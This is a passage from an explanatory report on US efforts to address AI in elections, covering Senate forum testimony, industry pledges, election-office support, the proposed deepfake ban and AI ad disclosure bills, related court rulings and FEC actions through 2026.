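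He also wanted a law against jawboning, meaning government pressure on platforms to remove or limit legal posts by American citizens. The same law would explicitly allow law enforcement to give platforms evidence of foreign campaigns. The ban on jawboning fits poorly with Campbell's proposal, because legally requiring platforms to moderate lawful posts puts more pressure on them than a phone call from an official does.

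Benson focused on Section 230, the 1996 law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. She urged senators to make clear that it does not cover harmful content produced by a company's own AI models. Her argument is fairly strong because a chatbot's answer comes from the company's product, although the user's prompt also shapes that answer. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill to settle the question in June 2023. When Hawley tried to pass it by unanimous consent that December, Republican Ted Cruz objected.

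Huddleston wanted lawmakers to ask who was causing the harm, and then whether existing law already covered it, before they imposed new duties. She said the person responsible would often be a malicious user. In her view, companies could try different policies while the public learned what to trust. She warned that broad rules might also cover ordinary tools such as autocomplete and useful ones such as translation for voters.

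The cases since then only partly support her. The FCC applied a 1991 law to cloned voices within weeks of the New Hampshire call, but existing law failed against Mackey. It was also slow against Wohl and Burkman, which supports Hewitt's complaint about timing.

Not all conservatives at the forum shared Huddleston's caution. In *How AI Poses New Risks to Our Elections*, Frederick, writing for herself and not for the Heritage Foundation, favored labels and watermarks in campaigns, as well as AI systems that outsiders could audit. She also wanted developers to release certain models openly so that others could find and fix potential misuse. Open release would help auditors but make watermarking harder to enforce, because people who can modify a model can often remove its watermark.

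Congress did not pass the researcher-access bill before its term ended in January 2025. That month, President Trump signed an order against federal involvement in censoring Americans' speech, which set something like the limits on government pressure that Stamos wanted. In February, Trump's attorney general disbanded the FBI task force that dealt with foreign influence, dismantling part of the cooperation Stamos had meant to protect.

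### What the companies promised

Technology companies also promised disclosure rules of their own. Vorhaus wrote that Google would require advertisers to disclose digitally altered or generated material in election ads starting later in November 2023. Meta planned a similar rule for the start of 2024. Potts (2023) wrote that it would cover realistic images, video or audio showing a real person doing something they hadn't done, or people and events that didn't exist. Meta would reject ads that broke the rule and might penalize repeat offenders. But Potts also wrote that automatic detection of realistic AI-generated images was not possible. The rule would therefore depend heavily on advertisers' honesty.

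Masterson wrote that Microsoft attached Content Credentials to every picture from its Bing Image Creator and was committed to having Bing send voters with questions to their state's election site first. Cohen similarly argued that chatbots should direct people to election officials all year round, and that declining to answer was not enough. In January 2024, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would direct Americans with certain questions about voting to CanIVote.org, a site run by the National Association of Secretaries of State. Google instead had its Gemini chatbot decline to answer many election questions and suggest a Google search.

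Twenty companies, including Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections at the Munich Security Conference on February 16, 2024. They agreed to work on provenance and detection and to respond to deceptive election content, but did not promise to remove all of it. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, welcomed the pledge but argued in *Schatz Statement On Tech Companies’ Pledge To Label Election-Related Deepfake Content* (2024) that a law should require labels on all AI-generated content, whatever its subject.

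The accord, as its name shows, was written for a single year's elections. Some earlier promises also proved easy to withdraw. Potts had described nearly 100 fact-checking organizations around the world as an essential defense because Meta could not reliably detect AI content. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States and rely on notes written by users. Meta's rule on AI in ads is a separate policy.

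Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sent letters to several technology companies in March 2026 asking for new commitments before that year's midterms. Warner (2026) described voluntary efforts such as the accord and C2PA, along with a patchwork of state laws, as "some of the only meaningful interventions" available. He asked companies that make AI tools to attach to their output the credentials that Parsons had explained to the Senate more than two years earlier, and asked platforms to screen uploads for them.

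### Help for election offices

Norden wanted federal standards and a certification process for AI products, so that election officials could tell whether a product met a minimum level of quality before buying it. Auditors would keep checking products after offices began using them. Election offices had already been using simpler forms of AI for years, and Norden listed filtering spam, managing data and making a first comparison of signatures on mail ballots. He expected understaffed offices to adopt more AI, and feared that a visible failure would further damage public trust.

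Norden also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, to produce an election profile of its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework gives advice to any organization that uses AI, and a profile would adapt that advice for people who run elections. NIST had already drafted an election profile for cybersecurity. In July 2024 it published a profile for generative AI, but this was for organizations in general.

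Norden asked Congress to pay for the extra work that standards would require. He wanted more advisers from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect election systems from attack. He also suggested that the government verify election offices' social media accounts, as Germany had done for some of its agencies. Verification would be an inexpensive defense against the impersonation Cohen feared, though it wouldn't help with phone calls.

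Some participants also wanted to protect voter rolls from careless uses of AI. Benson asked Congress to specify how officials may use AI when removing names from the rolls. Norden wanted states to limit the evidence, including AI-assisted matches, that private citizens could use to challenge a voter's registration. Chertoff thought a human should make the final decision on any important matter where AI contributed to the decision.

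Campbell proposed a task force from the Election Assistance Commission, the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security to monitor AI's effects on the 2024 election in real time. She also asked for a government study of the risks to election offices and their suppliers. Federal agencies did some of this monitoring without her task force. On November 1, 2024, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued a joint statement on Russian efforts to influence the election.

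Klobuchar and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, took up the more modest of these ideas in the Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act (S. 3897), which they introduced in March 2024. The bill would have required the Election Assistance Commission to work with NIST on voluntary guidelines for election offices, covering the uses and risks of AI, cybersecurity and false information about elections. The commission would also have studied how AI affected the 2024 elections. The bill did not include the certification or auditing that Norden wanted.

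The bill's modest scope helped it politically. The Rules Committee approved it in May 2024 along with two bills on AI in political ads. It was the only one of the three to win Republican votes, according to Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections*. It lapsed when the Congress ended in January 2025.

In May 2024 Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, told senators that the country was much better at protecting elections and spotting foreign disinformation than in 2016, as Fortune (2024) reported. Existing federal support shrank in early 2025, when CISA put staff who had worked on election disinformation on leave, paused its election security work for a review, and stopped funding a network that election offices used to share warnings about cyberattacks. Benson had argued that states facing attackers with national resources should have national resources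 for their defense. By March 2026 Warner was citing an "abrupt pullback in federal resources" as a reason for technology companies to work more closely with state and local election officials.

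## What would the Senate bills on AI political ads do, and why are they disputed?

When the forum met, Klobuchar was leading two bills on AI-made political ads. One was a deepfake ban, which would prohibit distributing certain deceptive AI-made content about candidates. The other was a disclosure rule, which would require a label on political content made with AI. Four months later she introduced another disclosure rule with Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican. All three bills would amend the Federal Election Campaign Act, so they cover only federal races. Congress has passed none of them.

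### What the three bills would do

The ban is the U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2023), or S. 2770, which Klobuchar introduced with Republican Josh Hawley. It would bar anyone from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-made images, audio or video of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. The material must look authentic and be likely to mislead a "reasonable person" who has considered its quality and where it appeared, either by giving them a fundamentally different understanding than the unaltered original would have or by making them believe that people said or did things they didn't.

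The older disclosure bill is the U.S. Senate's *Require the Exposure of AI-Led Political Advertisements Act* (2023), usually called the REAL act. It would require a label on any political ad containing an image or footage that AI generated "in whole or in part". That wording is broad enough to cover a retouched background, but it leaves out sound, so an ad that played a cloned voice over ordinary photographs would need no label.

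Klobuchar and Murkowski fixed both problems in the *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2024* (S. 3875), which covers audio and exempts minor edits such as cropping and color correction.

| | Deepfake ban (S. 2770) | REAL act (S. 1596) | AI Transparency act (S. 3875) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone | Sponsors of ads already subject to federal disclaimer rules, and of paid election ads on large online platforms | Anyone who pays for a covered political ad |
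| Content | Realistic AI-made images, audio or video that would mislead a reasonable person | Images or video made wholly or partly with AI | Images, audio or video that AI created or materially altered |
| Period | All year | As under existing ad rules | All year for fundraising and direct appeals to vote for or against someone; otherwise from 120 days before the primary until the general election |
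| Exceptions | Satire, parody, and news coverage that flags the fake | None for satire or minor edits | Minor edits that don't change a reasonable person's understanding |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits by the candidate | Federal Election Commission (FEC), under its existing powers | FEC fines of up to $50,000 per ad |

Under the ban, a candidate could ask a court to stop the distribution, and the court would have to give the case priority. The candidate could also seek damages, but would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil suits.

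S. 3875 relies on the FEC instead and tries to make it act faster. Advertisers who missed the deadline for answering a complaint would be treated as admitting the facts alleged, and people whose complaints the FEC neglected could go to court after 45 days instead of 120. The bill also offers model labels that advertisers could use to be sure of complying. In a radio ad, the label would be a statement of at least four seconds that the sponsor "used artificial intelligence to generate the contents of this communication". That would take up more than a quarter of a 15-second ad, and the wording would be misleading if AI had made only one picture in a television ad.

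The fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire would probably have violated both the ban and S. 3875, but it would not have violated the REAL Act, because it contained no pictures.

### The Bo Hines ad

A 2022 ad shows how a ban and a label requirement differ. In it, a synthetic version of Bo Hines, a Republican running for Congress in North Carolina, spoke words that the real Hines had said. Both disclosure rules would require a label because AI generated the footage. S. 3875's exemption for minor edits would not apply, since the whole performance was invented.

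Whether the ad would be legal under the ban depends on how a judge reads one clause. Viewers would be right to conclude that Hines had said these things, but the ban also covers footage that would make a reasonable person believe it accurately shows "any appearance, speech, or expressive conduct" that never happened. A judge could find the ad illegal because Hines did not say the words with the face and tone shown. Another judge could allow it by relying on the word "materially", which the prohibition uses but the bill does not define. A cautious campaign lawyer would probably advise against running the ad.

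In October 2025, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee posted an AI-generated video of Schumer saying a line about the government shutdown that he had given to a news site. The quote was real and the video had a small AI label, but his delivery was fabricated. It is even less clear that the ban would have covered this video, because the ban protects candidates and Schumer's seat was not up for election until 2028.

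### The case against the bills

A law that restricts speech because of its content usually faces strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test. To pass, the law must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Cohn argued at the September 2023 hearing of the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration that a ban on AI-made political content would fail that test.

The First Amendment protects even false political speech, and he began by arguing that voters should decide what is true in a campaign. He added that a technically false clip can make a true point, which fairly describes the Hines ad.

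Cohn also objected to a ban that applies to anyone, anywhere, at any time, however small the audience. This criticism fits S. 2770 well, because the bill would treat a person who shares a clip with a few friends the same as a national campaign. It also has no time window, although the heading of its main section refers to the period "prior to election".

Cohn also thought a law about AI would miss much of the deception it was meant to stop. In 2012, Mitt Romney's campaign edited a Barack Obama speech so that he seemed to belittle business owners' work. In 2020, critics accused Joe Biden's campaign of cutting about 19 sentences from a Donald Trump speech so that he seemed to call COVID-19 a hoax. Neither edit needed AI. Cohn thought that Congress could teach people to spot fakes and that opponents could answer false ads with true ones.

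Critics also argued that disclosure rules could cover harmless uses of AI. In her forum statement, *AI, Elections & Democracy* (2023), Huddleston warned that a broad definition could require a warning label on an ad that used a photo filter or a GIF. She noted that a law can burden political speech by requiring words as well as by prohibiting them. Neil Chilson, a former technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told the hearing that AI helps produce every picture taken on a new iPhone, so lawyers would label almost everything to be safe. Cohn thought this would also help liars, because viewers would treat honest and deceptive ads with the same suspicion.

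### The supporters' replies

Trevor Potter, a Republican former chairman of the FEC, replied to Cohn at the hearing by distinguishing between describing an opponent and impersonating one. Potter argued that a candidate may misrepresent a rival's position, or even quote the rival unfairly, because that is the candidate's own speech. But creating a recording of the rival saying something he never said falsifies the speaker, and Potter saw no First Amendment right to do that. He accepted the edited Obama and Trump clips because the men had really said the words.

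He also doubted that counterspeech would work. If voters see what looks like a secret recording of a candidate making racist remarks, the candidate can only say that it is fake, and the voters must decide whether to believe the denial or what they saw.

Klobuchar cited a recent Supreme Court opinion stating that the First Amendment does not protect fraud. Cohn answered that fraud normally requires a victim who relied on the lie and suffered damage, and that a ban would assume both. When Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed him about realistic fakes that make a senator appear to say things the senator never said, Cohn agreed in principle that some deception could be regulated, but he doubted whether anyone could write a law narrow enough to survive a court challenge.

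Potter's test is clearer than the one in S. 2770. The Hines ad would probably be legal under his test, since Hines said the words, but the bill doesn't make clear whether it would be. The same problem arose when Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, asked whether software that made President Biden look younger could violate a ban. Chilson thought it potentially could. Klobuchar replied that her bill was not about cosmetic changes, but its text covers "any appearance" that a person did not actually have, and the amended version still has no exception for minor edits.

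She did take the criticism of labels seriously. At the end of the hearing, she said that working out which ads should need a disclaimer had been the most eye-opening part. As a result, S. 3875 exempts minor edits.

### What courts have done with state laws

States have tested some of these arguments. California enacted a ban in September 2024, partly in response to a video by Christopher Kohls that mocked Kamala Harris using a clone of her voice. Kohls sued, and in October John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, blocked most of the law, saying it restricted speech more broadly than the Constitution allows. He left in place a requirement that audio-only fakes include a spoken disclosure. In August 2025 he struck the ban down.

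Mendez largely accepted the kind of argument Cohn had made, including the point about counterspeech. The ruling counts against S. 2770 because the California law was narrower in some ways. It applied mainly in the 120 days before an election and required a likelihood of harm to the candidate. But it was broader in other ways, since it let members of the public who received a fake sue and protected parody only if it carried a label, which would have filled Kohls's screen. The Senate bill lets only candidates sue and exempts parody without a label. A trial judge's ruling also doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

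Minnesota's ban has lasted longer. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, asked for an order blocking it. In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino refused because Kohls's labeled parodies did not appear to violate the law and Franson had waited too long to sue. She did not rule that the ban was constitutional. She also threw out a declaration by the state's expert on misinformation, who had used a chatbot to help write it, because it cited articles that didn't exist. The social media company X also challenged the ban that April.

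Disclosure rules have better precedents than bans. The Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld them, as Klobuchar pointed out, and Potter cited *Citizens United*, the 2010 campaign finance case, on voters' need to know who is speaking. But those rules tell voters who paid for an ad, and Mitch McConnell of Kentucky, then the Senate's Republican leader, objected that Congress had never used disclaimers to regulate an ad's content, according to IssueVoter's *Should Congress Ban AI-Generated Misinformation in Federal Campaigns?* AI labels are therefore likely to fare better in court than bans, but the older cases don't settle whether requiring them is constitutional.

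Klobuchar counted 18 states with laws on AI in elections by July 2024. The number had risen to 28 by October 2025. Most of these laws allow deepfakes that carry a disclosure. The Capitolist reported on a relatively narrow Florida bill that required a label when AI-made content showed a real person doing something that hadn't happened, so it would not cover most of Huddleston's examples.

### Support at the forum

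After the forum, Schumer told reporters that there was "a lot of favorability" for the ban but that the consensus was not "universal" (Lima-Strong, 2023, *Schumer previews plan to tackle AI in elections, privacy*, The Washington Post). His account is believable because Benson wanted federal legislation and Frederick favored labels, while Cohn and Huddleston had argued against broad rules.

The technology industry was receptive to the general idea. On the day of the forum, the trade group TechNet said that campaign content that intentionally and fraudulently misrepresents candidates "must be barred", without endorsing any particular bill. Klobuchar claimed that Meta and Google had endorsed her legislation, but her later words cast doubt on this. When she asked the Senate to pass the ban in July 2024, she listed OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce as supporters, according to the Congressional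 Record's *Unanimous Consent Request* (2024). She had good reason to name Meta and Google if she could. The two companies may have said something encouraging at the forum, but they probably did not formally endorse the legislation.

In the same July debate, Klobuchar said the forum had produced a consensus that federal legislation was necessary, with labels for some ads and removal for others. Schumer's description on the day of the forum was more cautious and fits the written statements better.

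### Committee votes and blocked requests

The Rules Committee took up the ban and S. 3875 on May 15, 2024. The day before, opponents sent the committee TechFreedom's *Coalition Letter S. 2770 The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2024), which called the ban a "sweeping, content-based prohibition of core political speech". The Campaign Legal Center (2024), which Potter founded, wrote that the ban was narrowly tailored to the most harmful uses of AI.

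The committee amended both bills before approving them. It removed a provision from the ban that would have automatically treated every violation as defamation. Chilson had warned that this provision would frighten campaign lawyers. The committee also adopted a longer definition of AI, although it refers to "natural learning processing", apparently a mistake for natural language processing. McConnell had complained that Congress had not even settled on a definition of AI.

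The bills' Republican sponsors, including Hawley, Murkowski and Collins, were not on the committee, and no Republican on the committee voted for either bill.

The forum's hosts released their AI roadmap the same day. It encouraged work on watermarking and provenance, and asked companies to protect the coming election against objectively false AI content while respecting the First Amendment. It also proposed grants for election offices, which Route Fifty's *Proposed federal AI roadmap would fund local election offices* (2024) emphasized. The passage on elections endorsed neither of Klobuchar's bills, though Schumer had praised her work at the forum. The roadmap needed the agreement of two Republican hosts, which may explain the omission.

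On July 31, Klobuchar tried to pass both bills by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's senior Republican, objected to each. She exaggerated when she said the ban would prohibit ads made with commonly used editing programs, because it covers only material that would mislead a reasonable person. She had a stronger argument when she complained about vague terms. She opposed the other bill, S. 3875, because it resembled earlier Democratic bills on political advertising that had failed.

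Klobuchar's main example that day was Kohls's Harris video, which Elon Musk had just shared on X without a label. According to the Congressional Record, she accepted that the ban would not cover the video because it was a parody, but said S. 3875 would especially help in such cases. The version of S. 3875 she was asking the Senate to pass applies only when someone spends money to finance an ad, so a parody that spreads through free posts might well not be covered.

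Both bills lapsed in January 2025. Klobuchar and Hawley reintroduced the ban on March 31 as S. 1213, and LegiScan's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) lists no action after its referral to the Rules Committee, which McConnell now chairs. The bill will lapse again unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

### The FEC and the 2026 campaigns

Federal law already forbids candidates and their agents from fraudulently claiming to speak or act for another candidate or party in a way that damages them. The advocacy group Public Citizen asked the FEC to make clear that this covers deepfakes. The commission deadlocked in June 2023 and then invited public comments. In September 2024, it declined to write a new rule and instead issued an interpretation that the existing ban applies whatever the technology.

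This was helpful but limited, since the main ban doesn't apply to independent groups or private citizens. The U.S. Senate's *AI Ads Act* (2026), which Adam Schiff of California introduced in July, would extend the ban to everyone, mention AI explicitly and drop the damage requirement. Schiff's office said the bill would write bipartisan FEC recommendations into law. It is a smaller change than S. 2770, because it targets people who fraudulently pose as a campaign rather than creating a new category of forbidden images.

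AI-made ads had become common by then. Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms* counted at least 15 campaign ads containing AI-generated content between November 2025 and March 2026. Many of the best-known examples were not meant to pass as real. *Democrats vs. the AI Ad Machine*, a WSJ Free Expression opinion piece critical of Schiff's bill, describes a fan-made video that showed Spencer Pratt, a Republican candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman fighting Mayor Karen Bass as the Joker.

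Tani (2026), in *Senate Democrat’s new bills would restrict AI-powered ads and paid influencers*, traced the AI Ads Act partly to Pratt's mayoral campaign and its many AI-made videos. But neither Schiff's bill nor any of Klobuchar's three would have covered that race, because it was not a federal election.
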